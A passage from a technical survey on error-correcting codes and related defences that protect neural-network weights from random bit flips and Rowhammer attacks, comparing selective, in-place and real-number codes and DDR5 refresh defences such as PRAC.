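Most bits in a model can flip without visible harm, so a designer can save check bits by protecting only the important ones, a technique called selective protection. The general idea predates its use in neural networks. Mubarik and colleagues credit a 2016 design for signal processors that gave high-order bits a stronger code than low-order bits.

Huang and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2020, by their own account for the first time. Their method chooses a mask for each layer, which marks the bit positions to protect in every weight of that layer. A learning algorithm proposes a set of masks, flips unprotected bits at random, measures the accuracy and uses the result to improve the masks. The designer sets a target for the redundancy, which is the number of check bits divided by the number of weight bits:

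r = (protected bits / all weight bits) × (n − k) / k

The main test used ResNet-18 with 32-bit floating-point weights to classify small images into ten classes, with 1% of all bits flipped. This very high error rate needs a strong code, so Huang and colleagues used a BCH code that adds 1,469 check bits to every 6,722 data bits and corrects up to 115 flips.

| What the code covers | Redundancy needed | Average bits protected per weight |
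|---|---|---|
| Every bit | 21.9% | 32 |
| The same number of top bits in every layer | 4.5% | 6.6 |
| Bits chosen separately for each layer | 3.9% | 5.7 |

The simple rule needs only a fifth of the check bits of full protection, which accounts for most of the saving. The learned masks reduce the redundancy by 14.3% compared with the simple rule, and would reduce it by 25.7% with an ideal code.

In some layers, the algorithm's masks skipped the second and third exponent bits and protected less significant ones instead. Those two bits are almost always 1 in trained weights, so they can usually flip only to 0, which is harmless. A lower exponent bit is more often 0, so it can more often flip in the harmful direction, to 1. For 8-bit fixed-point weights, a simpler version that always protects the top bits, and uses the learning algorithm only to choose how many in each layer, worked about as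 well as the masks. Overall, both versions clearly beat the rule that protects the same number of bits in every layer.

The saving depends on how the protected bits are packed into blocks. Suppose only the top two bits of each int8 weight in the 250 kB model need protection.

| Method | Check bits per block | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Protect all 64 bits of eight weights | 8 | 31 kB |
| Protect the top two bits of eight weights | 6 | 23 kB |
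| Protect the top two bits of 32 weights | 8 | 8 kB |

Leaving three quarters of the bits in a block unprotected saves only two check bits, because the number of check bits grows slowly with block size. To save three quarters of the check bits, the code has to gather protected bits from four times as many weights, so the decoder must read 32 weights to check any one of them. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, each codeword covers more than a thousand weights. That suits a model the device decodes once while loading, but would be slow for reading individual weights during inference.

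Mubarik and colleagues found the same limit. In 16 models, they flipped one bit position at a time in every value they tested and counted how many of the lowest bits could be wrong before quality fell noticeably. For classifiers, that meant a drop of one percentage point. The most sensitive models, which generate images, tolerated errors in the lowest 6 bits of float16 and the lowest 4 of bfloat16. MobileNetV3-Large, a classifier designed for phones, tolerated errors in all ten fraction bits of float16.

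The reported ECC saving of 37.5% to 62.5% is the share of bits left unprotected. The circuit still stores 8 check bits for every 128 data bits, one fewer than ordinary SECDED at that width. It also can't reliably detect double errors, and restoring that ability takes one more check bit, which cancels the memory saving. The real gain is that the decoder and encoder are 27.8% smaller.

They also propose running the less important bits at 1.2 volts instead of 1.8, and report about 17% less energy per read for bfloat16, not counting the circuits that connect the two voltages. With those circuits included, they report a net saving of 6.3 femtojoules per read. Other figures in the paper imply that a read takes about 760 femtojoules, so the net saving would be under 1%. That is hard to reconcile with the 17% figure, and the energy benefit remains uncertain.

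ResNet-50 kept its 81.25% accuracy on ImageNet with one in a thousand unprotected bits and one in ten million protected bits wrong. But the design applies only to activations and other intermediate results. Mubarik and colleagues keep full ECC on the weights because the device loads them once and reuses them. They suggest that the low fraction bits of weights could also go unprotected, but leave this to future work. They also find no bits that can go unprotected in eight-bit and four-bit floating-point numbers, so the savings shrink in the compact formats often used on small devices.

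Hassan and Rehman also rank the bits, but they put five check bits inside a 16-bit word, so their scheme adds no memory. In their tests, errors in the sign and upper exponent bits reduced accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while errors in the lowest three fraction bits had almost no effect. A code that corrects any single flip in the word, and any two or three adjacent flips, has to distinguish 46 cases, but five check bits give only 32 syndromes. Their code uses 28 of these for the most important bits, including the check bits, and the other four for single flips in bits of medium importance, leaving the lowest three bits unprotected.

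This cuts the logic for encoding and decoding by up to 30% compared with full protection. On a test with 100 image classes, MobileNetV2 scored 79.2% in the new format and 79.6% in 32-bit floating point, and ResNet-18 scored 80.3% in both. All 32 syndromes are in use, so the decoder has none left to report an error it cannot correct. Two flips that are far apart in the word can therefore cause a miscorrection or go undetected.

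Hassan and Rehman also converted five language models and found no loss of accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because two of the models scored 43% on a test with two possible answers, both before and after conversion. They did no better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. These conversions also involved no bit flips.

Selective protection defends against random faults, but an attacker who knows which bits are unprotected can target them. When the DeepHammer experiments excluded the most damaging bits from the search, it still found others that did nearly as much harm.

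### The faults that matter on small devices

Rowhammer is a minor threat on small devices. Most microcontrollers have no DRAM, which the attack requires, and many edge boards run only the manufacturer's software. An attacker would first have to get code onto the board, and might then have easier ways to interfere with the model.

Radiation rarely flips a bit in any one device. Mubarik and colleagues assume 1,000 flips per megabit of SRAM per billion hours at ground level, and Hassan and Rehman cite a similar rate for a 45-nanometre chip. At that rate, a 250 kB model would have one flip in about 57 years, and in an int8 model that flip would most likely do no visible harm. Across a million devices, there would still be about two flips an hour. That is a good reason to use ECC in cars and medical equipment, but a weak one in toys.

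A single particle can also flip several neighbouring cells, and SECDED cannot correct these flips if the cells belong to the same codeword. Chip designers prevent this by interleaving codewords, so that neighbouring cells hold bits from different ones. In a modelled comparison by Mubarik and colleagues, interleaving two codewords corrected every pair of adjacent flips and used 56% of the circuit area of a double-error-correcting BCH code. Interleaving three also corrected every group of three adjacent flips and used 85% of the BCH code's area.

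ECC has more errors to correct when designers reduce the supply voltage to save energy, because the weakest SRAM cells begin to fail. Mubarik and colleagues store their less important bits at a voltage where one in 10,000 is wrong. A 250 kB model stored at that voltage would have about 200 wrong bits from the start, many of them in the same weak cells every time. SECDED with 64-bit blocks would leave less than one uncorrectable block on average. The check bits can be worth adding here if the lower voltage saves more energy than the decoder and the extra cells use.

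Physical fault injection requires physical access to the device. The attacker can disturb the power supply or use an electromagnetic pulse or a laser to change bits in memory or disrupt the processor. ECC can correct single flips in the stored data, but it doesn't protect against faults that change the data after decoding or make the processor skip an instruction. The attacker may also be able to rewrite the flash and store valid check bits for the altered weights, since computing check bits requires no secret.

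## Codes that fit inside the weights

In-place ECC stores its check bits inside the weights, so it needs no extra memory and works on machines without ECC memory. This usually changes the weights slightly.

### A spare bit in most int8 weights

Most weights in a trained network are small compared with the largest one. Guan, Ning and colleagues measured this in nine image classifiers with int8 weights in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019). In ResNet-18, 99.98% of the weights had absolute values below 64. SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, had the lowest share of the nine, at 99.78%.

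A number between −64 and 63 fits in seven bits. When it is stored in eight, the second bit always repeats the sign bit, as in 30 (00011110) and −41 (11010111). An encoder can therefore overwrite the second bit, and a decoder can restore it by copying the sign bit.

Eight neighbouring int8 weights fill 64 bits. If seven of them are small enough to fit in seven bits each, the block holds 57 bits of data and has seven bits free, whatever the value of the eighth weight. A SECDED code for 57 data bits needs seven check bits, six to locate a flip and one for overall parity, so the resulting (64,57) code fills the block exactly.

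The table shows a worked example for one block. It uses Hamming's numbering, so the data bits fill the positions from 3 to 63 that are not powers of two. In memory, each of the first seven weights holds one check bit, stored as its second bit.

| Weight | Original byte | Check bit | Stored byte | Stored byte read as a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 00001100 | 0 | 00001100 | 12 |
| −5 | 11111011 | 1 | 11111011 | −5 |
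| 30 | 00011110 | 1 | 01011110 | 94 |
| 0 | 00000000 | 1 | 01000000 | 64 |
| −41 | 11010111 | 1 | 11010111 | −41 |
| 7 | 00000111 | 0 | 00000111 | 7 |
| 3 | 00000011 | 0 | 00000011 | 3 |
| −90 | 10100110 | none | 10100110 | −90 |

Suppose the sign bit of the third weight flips. Without a code, this would change the weight from 30 to −98. With the code, the flip makes the total number of ones odd, and the syndrome is 20, the bit's position in the code. The decoder flips the bit back, copies each sign bit into the bit after it, and returns the original eight weights.

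Every read has to go through the decoder, because a program that skips it reads 94 instead of 30 and 64 instead of 0. Guan and colleagues propose decoding in the ECC hardware, which takes only some extra wiring and adds no delay. Ordinary memory controllers do not have that wiring, so on existing machines software would have to decode the weights, most likely once while loading the model. The decoded copy in memory would then have no protection.

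Copying the sign also limits the damage when an error in the sign bit of one of the first seven weights gets past the code. The copied bit changes too, so the weight moves by 64 steps instead of 128. In the example, 30 would become −34.

Guan and colleagues describe the protection as equal to that of the usual (72,64) code. The two codes give the same guarantee but handle errors outside it differently. Random double flips are about a fifth less common with the (64,57) code because its shorter codeword has fewer pairs of bits. However, it handles triple flips worse. It uses every possible syndrome, so its decoder mistakes every triple flip for a single one, whereas the (72,64) decoder reports nearly half of them.

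### Training the weights to fit

Large weights are rare, but they occur about equally often at each of the eight positions in a block, and recording their positions would take extra memory. Guan and colleagues instead retrain the model so that only the eighth position can hold a large weight.

They first tried a standard method for constrained optimisation, but it did not reduce the number of misplaced large weights. A cruder method worked. After every training step, the program rounds the weights to int8 and clamps any value in the first seven positions to the range from −64 to 63. The next step adjusts the other weights to compensate.

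SqueezeNet's int8 accuracy on ImageNet was 57.01%. It fell to 11.54% after the first step of the new training and recovered to 57.11% after 46,000 steps, or about four passes through the training data. VGG-16 needed 20 passes and ended at 71.50%, compared with 71.51% before. The other models recovered within a few thousand steps. Training stopped as soon as the clamped model matched the original int8 accuracy, which partly explains why the final accuracies are so close to the originals.

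The model therefore loses almost no accuracy, but someone has to retrain it, which requires the training data. Guan and colleagues compared the method with ordinary hardware ECC in simulated fault tests on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, and report comparable protection.

The paper appeared before DDR5 was in general use, but the code could help with DDR5 memory too. In a typical DDR5 module without ECC, four x8 chips share each access. If the controller spreads the bytes over the chips in turn, each in-place block of eight neighbouring weights contains only 16 of the 128 data bits in any on-die codeword. When the on-die code fails and delivers two wrong data bits, both fall in the same block about 12% of the time. The in-place decoder would report the error in those cases and repair both bits in the other 88%. This estimate holds only for flips at random positions, because an attacker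 who knows the arrangement could look for worse combinations.

The same idea should work for float16. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, so it carries no information once the few larger weights are clamped. Eight float16 weights have 128 bits, and using their top exponent bits for the code leaves 120 data bits, for which SECDED needs exactly eight check bits. The decoder would always write a 0 back into the top exponent bit, so the flip that ruins float16 models could never reach the model, even if the rest of the code failed. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 scheme by Ruiz and colleagues that protects floating-point classifiers without extra space.

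### Embedding check bits without retraining

Many people who deploy a model did not train it and do not have the training data, so several later schemes change the stored weights slightly instead of retraining. Lu and colleagues describe a 2021 scheme by Burel, Evans and Anghel that adjusts the lowest bit of each weight so that the weight passes a parity check. This changes an int8 weight by at most one step. Parity alone can detect a single flip but cannot locate it.

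Value-aware parity insertion (Lee and Yang, 2022) places check bits in the weights, taking each weight's size into account. E3-CODE (Kamineni and colleagues, 2026) also stores check bits in the weights and applies one rule to all layers. Rahaman and colleagues list both as schemes that need no retraining and have been tested only on image classifiers.

The 2025 scheme of Raji and colleagues, which sets a weight to zero after a double flip, needs no retraining either, but it isn't in-place because it stores its check bits separately. In their LeNet simulations at an error rate of 10^−3, SECDED without zeroing gave 98.3% accuracy when errors hit only the convolutional layers and 68.5% when they hit only the fully connected ones. This gap may not mean that the fully connected layers are more fragile, since they hold 99% of LeNet's weights and so receive about a hundred times as many flips. Raji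 and colleagues also compare their method with an earlier one that masks faulty weights, reporting 98.9% accuracy with 181 faults against 64.3% with 16, but these figures come from different experiments.

The next table shows how the embedded codes performed when bursts of errors corrupted 6% of the bits. SANAI, the scheme by Rahaman and colleagues, spreads its check bits across layers. Weight nulling, from 2017, sets weights to zero when it detects an error. The last column gives accuracy relative to the same model without errors, averaged over eight tests.

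| Scheme | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Earlier schemes' models, no errors* | 82.0% | 76.1% | 71.5% | |
| Weight nulling | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Lowest-bit parity (Burel) | 10.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Value-aware parity | 77.5% | 65.1% | 20.9% | 58% |
| E3-CODE | 78.8% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H, a stronger version | 81.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% | 94% |
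| *SANAI's models, no errors* | 95.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% | |
| SANAI | 94.5% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 97% |

All of these results come from simulation. At an error rate of 1.5%, every scheme in the table still worked well on the two ResNets. Value-aware parity kept ResNet-50 at 75.9% accuracy, and both versions of E3-CODE did about the same.

The E3-CODE team produced the figures for the first five schemes on its own models, and the SANAI team tested its scheme on different ones. Two researchers, Habibur Rahaman and Swarup Bhunia, belong to both teams. SANAI did better than E3-CODE-H on average, but mainly on compact networks such as MobileNet-V2. On ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with ImageNet, E3-CODE-H kept the larger share of its accuracy, by about one percentage point.

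SANAI's ImageNet scores also look oddly high. Rahaman and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 76.1% for an int8 ResNet-18, while Guan and colleagues measured 69.1% for the same network. Both teams downloaded their trained weights from the same library, so the SANAI tests probably used an easier set of images.

### Spreading the check bits across layers

Most embedded codes store check bits beside the data they protect, but SANAI stores them in different layers. It first flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and records how much accuracy falls. It then protects the most fragile layers, which usually hold 10% to 40% of all weights, and puts their check bits in the other layers. This extends the selective protection of Huang and colleagues, who chose important bits within each layer.

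In the protected layers, SANAI encodes only the top three or four bits of each weight. Its stronger BCH code adds 88 check bits to every 48 data bits and corrects up to 12 flips. The lighter code adds 32 check bits to every 96 data bits and corrects up to four flips. The encoder writes the check bits into the low bits of the carrier weights, up to five bits in each. A secret key determines how to read those bits and which weights share a codeword.

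A simple balance limits how much of the model SANAI can protect. Suppose a fraction ρ of the weights is protected, in the top *K* bits, with the stronger code. The check bits per weight of the whole model, and the room for them, are

needed: ρ × K × 88/48

available: (1 − ρ) × 5

With *K* = 3, the two are equal at ρ = 0.48, so the code can protect at most 48% of the weights. With *K* = 4, the limit is about 41%, which is close to the share protected in most of the ImageNet tests. If the check bits do not all fit, the encoder puts the rest in the low bits of the protected layers.

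Rahaman and colleagues report that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of the original at bit error rates up to 12%. ResNet-50 fell from 94.9% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10, but the vision transformer ViT-B/16 fell further, from 85.6% to 77.9% on ImageNet.

The main results assume that errors occur only in the protected layers, not in the layers with the check bits. The paper cites low supply voltage and Rowhammer to justify this, but low voltage affects the whole memory, and an attacker can choose where to hammer.

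The team also ran one test with errors in every layer, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.9% at an error rate of 6%, and to 89.3% at 12%. The 89.3% is hard to explain, because most weights in this test had no protection and most codewords should have failed at that error rate. A codeword with its check bits has more than 120 bits, so about 15 would be wrong at 12%, and the code corrects only 12. By the paper's own rule, the code is reliable only at error rates below 9.4%.

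The claim also does not hold for all language models. Rahaman and colleagues tested language models at error rates of up to 8%, with 40% of the weights protected.

| Model | Measure | No errors | 3% | 6% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 7.95 | 7.95 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| GPT-2 | Perplexity | 42.9 | 46.8 | 61.1 | 1,909 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 68.5% | 64.2% | 57.6% | – |
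| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 77.9% | 70.1% | 51.9% | – |

At a rate of 6%, Qwen2.5-7B lost 26 points on the exam, although its perplexity did not change. Part of the reason is that the check bits were in clean layers in the perplexity runs, while some of them were in the layers with errors in the exam runs. The exam runs are closer to how a real memory would behave.

Even so, these error rates are all thousands of times higher than those of usable memory. For a fleet of ordinary servers or microcontrollers, a single-error-correcting code that fits in the spare bits already corrects most errors.

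### Why int4 leaves too little room

In-place codes need bits that the model can spare, and compact formats have fewer of them. Rahaman and colleagues estimate the effect of moving from int8 to int4.

| | int8 | int4 |
|---|---|---|
| Check bits needed, share of model bits | about 13% | about 70% |
| Room for them, share of model bits | about 62% | about 18% |
| Check bits needed per weight | 1.0 | 2.8 |
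| Room per weight, in bits | 5.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows convert the shares into bits. An int4 model would need about four times as much room as it has. With fewer bits per weight, more layers become fragile and need protection, and the remaining layers have fewer low bits that can change without harm. Even int6 left too little room in the ImageNet models, though it worked on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 kept 93.6% at an error rate of 12%.

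These figures apply to SANAI's strong codes. A single-error-correcting code needs far less space, since seven check bits for sixteen int4 weights come to less than half a bit per weight. The method of Guan and colleagues faces a different problem with int4. In int8, the largest weight in a layer often sets the scale for the whole layer, so nearly all the others are below half of it. Int4 models usually have a separate scale for each small group of weights so that the values fill the range. If the weights in a group of 32 follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter exceed half of the largest. The bit after the sign is then in use much more often, and clamping the larger weights to free it would change the model considerably.

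This matters because large language models often run in int4 on small machines, which are the least likely to have ECC memory. For such a model, separately stored check bits are probably the better choice. They take up an eighth of the model's size, which is only 0.5 GB for a 4 GB model.

### Codes over real numbers

Lu and colleagues treat a weight as a number, whereas all the codes so far treat it as a string of bits. They change the weights of a layer so that certain sums of them equal zero, and an error then shows up as a nonzero sum.

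A small example shows how this can locate an error. The four weights 0.3, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 satisfy two conditions. They sum to zero, and they still sum to zero after each is multiplied by its position, from 1 to 4. If a fault changes the third weight to 2.1, the plain sum becomes 2 and the position-weighted sum becomes 6. If only one weight is wrong, the plain sum gives the size of the error, and the ratio of the sums, 6/2 = 3, gives its position. Subtracting 2 from the third weight restores 0.1.

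The full method uses hundreds of such conditions, so it can handle many errors at once. To encode a layer, the program takes the trained weights *h*₀ as one long vector and removes the part that violates the conditions:

h = h₀ − QQᵀh₀

Here the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the conditions. The result is the closest set of weights that satisfies all the conditions. The number of weights stays the same, and no retraining is necessary.

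If an unknown error *e* changes the stored weights from *h* to *h̃* = *h* + *e*, the decoder estimates *e* by solving a linear programme. It finds the error with the smallest sum of absolute values that, when subtracted from *h̃*, gives weights that meet every condition. When only a few weights are wrong and there are enough random conditions, this estimate is very likely to equal *e*, however large the error is.

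One type of condition lets the device detect errors with little computation. Lu and colleagues require the last row of the weight matrix to equal minus the sum of the other rows, so the layer's outputs before the activation function sum to zero for every input. The device can check this sum during inference and run the slow repair only if it isn't zero. The check also catches arithmetic errors, which ECC memory can't detect.

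Lu and colleagues tested two small cases in simulation. In a digit classifier, they protected the first layer, and accuracy stayed almost the same with up to 210 of its about 200,000 weights wrong. In a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, they protected only the output layer, and accuracy stayed stable with up to 210 of its 5,120 weights wrong, or 4%. They call it surprising that such strict conditions on the output layer didn't reduce accuracy.

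These tests used random errors with a standard deviation of 2, but a flipped exponent bit can produce 32,768 or infinity. The theory allows large errors, but an infinite weight would make every sum infinite, so the decoder would have to remove it first. The results are also given as accuracies, which do not show whether the decoder recovered every weight exactly.

Exact recovery would be difficult in any case because stored weights are rounded. The rounding error is tiny in float32, but in int8, rounding 256 weights in a column would typically shift their sum by about five steps, so the check would need a tolerance. It could still detect a flipped top bit, which changes a weight by 128 steps, but a flip in one of the lowest bits would be too small to distinguish from rounding error.

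The advantage of Lu and colleagues' real-number code over earlier codes is that the errors it corrects can be anywhere in a large group of weights (3,584 in the digit test), even right next to each other. Lu and colleagues also say that the number of errors their method can correct grows with the size of the model, while earlier codes correct only a constant number. But that constant is a limit per codeword, and a larger model has more codewords, so the total that earlier codes can correct also grows.

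The claim of no extra memory also needs a qualification, because the decoder needs access to the random conditions. The digit test uses 500 of them for each group, and each is a list of 3,584 numbers. That makes 1.8 million numbers, nine times as many as the layer has weights. Layers can share the conditions, or a program could regenerate them from a short seed.

### When the attacker knows the code

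An attacker who knows the layout can defeat the (64,57) code with only three flips in one block of eight weights, because the decoder never reports a triple flip. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for (72,64) SECDED, an estimated one in 2,000 suitable memory cells has the two vulnerable neighbours the attack requires, compared with about one in 3,000 for SECDED. The in-place code is therefore slightly worse than SECDED, but still far better than no code.

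Raji and colleagues' separate SECDED code also fails at three flips, but all three must fall within one 16-bit weight and its six check bits. Two flips only set the weight to zero, which rarely helps an attacker.

Value-aware parity and E3-CODE have no secret part, according to Rahaman and colleagues. Anyone who has the weights and knows the scheme can work out which bits form a codeword and flip more of them than the code can correct. Both schemes were designed for faults, and their published comparison covers only random bursts.

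The quick check in the real-number code has a simpler weakness. It tests only whether each column of weights adds up to zero. With integer weights, an attacker can flip the same bit in two weights of one column, from 0 to 1 in one and from 1 to 0 in the other. The changes cancel, so the outputs still add up to zero and the repair never starts. The random conditions would reveal the change, but the decoder uses them only after the quick check fails. Lu and colleagues did not test any attacks. Periodically checking all the conditions would fix this weakness.

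SANAI is the only one of these schemes with published attack tests, all of them simulated. Part of its defence does not depend on keeping anything secret from the attacker. In the version for language models, each codeword covers 12 weights and the code corrects up to 12 flips per codeword. An attack that flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors per codeword, one for each weight, so the decoder corrects them all. To defeat the code, an attacker has to flip at least 13 bits in one codeword, including two in the same weight.

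### What a secret key adds

SANAI's key scatters the weights of each codeword across a whole layer, which separates the neighbouring weights that the 2019 bit search tends to pick. Rahaman and colleagues tested two layouts with the lighter code by applying the same 500 flips to a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. When neighbouring weights shared codewords, 22 codewords had more than four errors and accuracy dropped to 10.1%, about chance level. With the secret layout, no codeword had more than three errors and accuracy was 94.9%.

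In another test, the attacker knows the code and places 13 flips in each codeword. The table gives the perplexity of Qwen2-0.5B after correction. Without an attack, it is 17.65.

| Flips | Public layout | Secret layout, no key | Secret layout, stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
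| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

The benefit of the secret layout depends on keeping the key secret. Without the key, the attacker achieved nothing with up to 1,300 flips. With the key, the attacker did more damage than under the public layout at four of the six budgets. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same was true at every budget the team tried with both layouts. The paper cites the result for 650 flips as evidence that the secret layout reduces the damage even if the attacker has the key, but the rest of the data do not support this.

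A key also does not protect weights outside the protected layers. SANAI could not undo the ten-flip attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 10% or 20% of the weights protected, because the attacked layer was not among them. With 30% protected, that layer was included and the MMLU score recovered fully. On ImageNet, 500 flips reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 1.5% even though the decoder repaired every codeword, because 90% of the model had no protection. An attacker with a copy of the weights can run the same layer test as the defender and target the unprotected layers.

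SANAI's companion hardware checker uses its key in a less useful way. It groups 16 neighbouring weights, stores 14 check bits in their lowest bits, and combines each check bit with a secret bit by exclusive-or (XOR). Rahaman and colleagues write that an attacker who lacks the secret cannot forge the check bits. But a bit flip is itself an XOR, so the secret bits cancel out of the syndrome:

s = H((c + z + e) + z) = H(c + e) = He

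Here *c* is the valid codeword, *z* the secret bits and *e* the attacker's flips. As with ordinary ECC, the result depends only on which bits flipped, so an attacker who knows the public layout can choose a pattern that passes, even with a better random generator for *z*.

The checker is still strong. Its code has distance 5, so it detects up to four flips in a block, and a pattern of flips can pass only if at least five vulnerable cells are in the right places. If 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, an eight-billion-weight model would almost certainly contain no such block. This protection comes from the code's distance and would be the same without a key. The checker's area, estimated with design software, is 0.41% of a small test accelerator, but nobody has built it as a chip. It can only detect errors, and software has to repair them.

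Rahaman and colleagues also suggest the key as a light protection against copying. With the wrong key, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 fell to 44.6% at an error rate of 3%, because the decoder could not repair the errors. However, a protected model runs normally without a decoder as long as its memory is sound, so someone who steals the file can run it from ordinary memory without the key.

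## Defences that do not depend on a code

Some defences avoid the limit on how many flips a code can handle per codeword by preventing flips or by checking the weights against a trusted record. Most preventive defences reduce speed somewhat, and the checks usually detect damage only after the model may have used the corrupted weights.

### Faster refresh

The simplest way to prevent Rowhammer flips is to refresh the memory more often, which gives an attacker less time to hammer a row between refreshes. When the Phoenix team tripled the refresh rate on its test systems, the flips stopped. The overhead was 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*. Faster refreshing works on memory already in use, which matters because nobody can update DRAM chips in the field, according to a statement from the researchers quoted by The Hacker News.

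Tripling the refresh rate might slow a language model by more than 8.4%, because a language model reads memory almost constantly and most programs do not. *PVAC* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip must refresh all its banks every 3,900 nanoseconds, and that each refresh takes 295 nanoseconds. Refresh therefore takes up 7.6% of the time at the normal rate and 22.7% at the tripled rate, which leaves about 16% less time for reading data.

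Faster refresh alone does not make hammering impossible. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, calculate that an attacker can activate rows in one bank up to 620,000 times in a 32-millisecond refresh period. They also cite recent tests in which bits in DDR5 chips flipped after 5,000 to 12,000 activations of each neighbour. Tripling the refresh rate still leaves time for about 200,000 activations per period. The tripled rate probably stopped Phoenix partly because it gave TRR, which acts during refresh commands, three times as many chances to intervene, and a better attack might still succeed.

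### Refresh management

With DDR5's refresh management (RFM), the memory controller counts the activations in each bank and, when the count passes a threshold, sends a command that gives the chip extra time for refreshes. *ARTA* (2026), a proposal for throttling suspicious memory traffic, gives a threshold of 32 activations and a pause of 410 nanoseconds as example values. With these values, an attacker who hammered one bank continuously would trigger a command about every 1.5 microseconds of hammering, and the bank would spend roughly a fifth of its time paused.

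The command does not specify a row, so the chip has to identify which rows are in danger, and Cojocar and Leong point out that it may lack the resources to do so. A variant called directed refresh management (DRFM) lets the controller specify the suspect row, and the chip then refreshes that row's neighbours. The controller can't choose the neighbours because the information about which rows are physically adjacent is available only inside the chip. Taneja and Qureshi report that each DRFM command stalls eight banks for 240 nanoseconds, or all 32 banks for 280 nanoseconds.

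There is little evidence yet of how well refresh management works in practice. None of the three processor platforms that Jattke monitored sent the refresh management command. Lin and colleagues suggest that its use in some GDDR6X memory may help explain why GPUThor caused no flips on certain cards, but they did not test this.

### PRAC: a counter for every row

TRR can miss an attack because it tracks only a few rows at a time. Per-row activation counting (PRAC) avoids this by giving every row its own counter, stored in extra cells of the row. JEDEC added it to the DDR5 standard in April 2024. Kim, Baek and colleagues describe how it works:

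1. Each time a row closes, the chip reads the row's counter, adds one and writes it back.
2. When a counter reaches a set threshold, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller.
3. The controller has up to 180 nanoseconds before it must respond, enough for about three more activations.
4. It then sends one, two or four refresh management commands, each of which blocks activations for 350 nanoseconds.
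5. During this pause, the chip refreshes the rows near the hammered one and resets the hammered row's counter.

The threshold has to be well below the number of activations that causes a flip, because several rows can disturb the same victim. Suppose a row fails after 6,000 disturbances in total, and the two nearest rows on each side affect it equally. The chip then has to act before any of these four rows reaches 1,500 activations. PRAC counts activations exactly, but the manufacturer still has to estimate how many are safe. PRAC does not measure how long a row stays open, so stopping RowPress requires a separate defence, such as closing rows promptly.

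Updating PRAC's counters slows the memory even when nobody is attacking. The time to close a row rises from 16 to 36 nanoseconds, and the minimum gap between activations in one bank rises from 48 to 52 nanoseconds. In simulations by Taneja and Qureshi, PRAC slowed 22 ordinary programs by 8.4% on average, the same figure as for tripled refresh. None of the programs was a neural network. Inference might slow down less, because it reads long runs of consecutive weights and can take more data from each open row, provided the controller keeps neighbouring addresses in the same row.

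An attacker can also trigger alerts deliberately to slow the machine. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), which proposes a different Rowhammer defence, each refresh management command during an alert stalls the whole memory channel. With four commands per alert, hammering one row would stall the channel about 3% of the time at a threshold of 1,000 and 30% at a threshold of 64. How much PRAC slows the machine therefore depends heavily on how easily the cells flip.

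Counters can fill up even on an idle machine. Kim, Baek and colleagues point out that ordinary refreshes also count as activations, while only refresh management commands reset the counters. In their model, with a threshold of 64, many counters reach the threshold together after about two seconds, and available bandwidth briefly falls from 92% to 21%. They calculated this drop rather than measuring it, and it supports their own rival design. Chips that tolerate thousands of activations could use a much higher threshold, so their counters would take far longer to fill.

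Researchers disagree about how secure PRAC is. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* cites work showing that advanced attacks can bypass it, while *Loaded Dice* describes two PRAC designs, QPRAC and MOAT, as secure even for memory whose bits flip after fewer than 100 activations. Both can be right, because the standard leaves important choices, including the threshold, to the manufacturer. Meyer and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the Phoenix results that future memory needs a principled defence such as per-row counters.

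It is unclear whether any DDR5 or LPDDR6 memory on sale in late 2026 supports PRAC. Google expects upcoming versions of both to support it, and Cojocar and Leong wrote in July 2026 that PRAC is optional in DDR5. Neither source names a product that supports it. PRAC works only if both the memory and the processor support it. The DDR5 standard forbids using PRAC and DRFM at the same time.

### Defences in the memory controller

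A defence in the processor's memory controller can protect modules that lack PRAC. Taneja and Qureshi expect this to matter for a long time, because today's DDR5 may stay in service for more than a decade now that large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers.

One old method, PARA, needs no counters. After each activation, the controller refreshes the row's neighbours with a small probability *p*. If cells flip after 3,000 activations of each neighbour, Taneja and Qureshi set *p* to 1/150. The chance that one hammered row escapes for 3,000 activations is then

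(1 − 1/150)^3000 ≈ e^−20 ≈ 2 × 10^−9

The attack works only if both neighbours escape the random refreshes, which lowers the chance to about 4 × 10^−18 per attempt. But these refreshes also occur when nobody is attacking, and in the simulations they slowed ordinary programs by 4.4%.

Microsoft's Sigries, which the company has deployed in its Azure Cobalt 200 processor, avoids most of this overhead. It divides each bank into sections and keeps a small table of the busiest rows in each. Ordinary programs never overflow the table, so they did not slow down in the simulations. If the table overflows, Sigries switches to random refreshes for several minutes.

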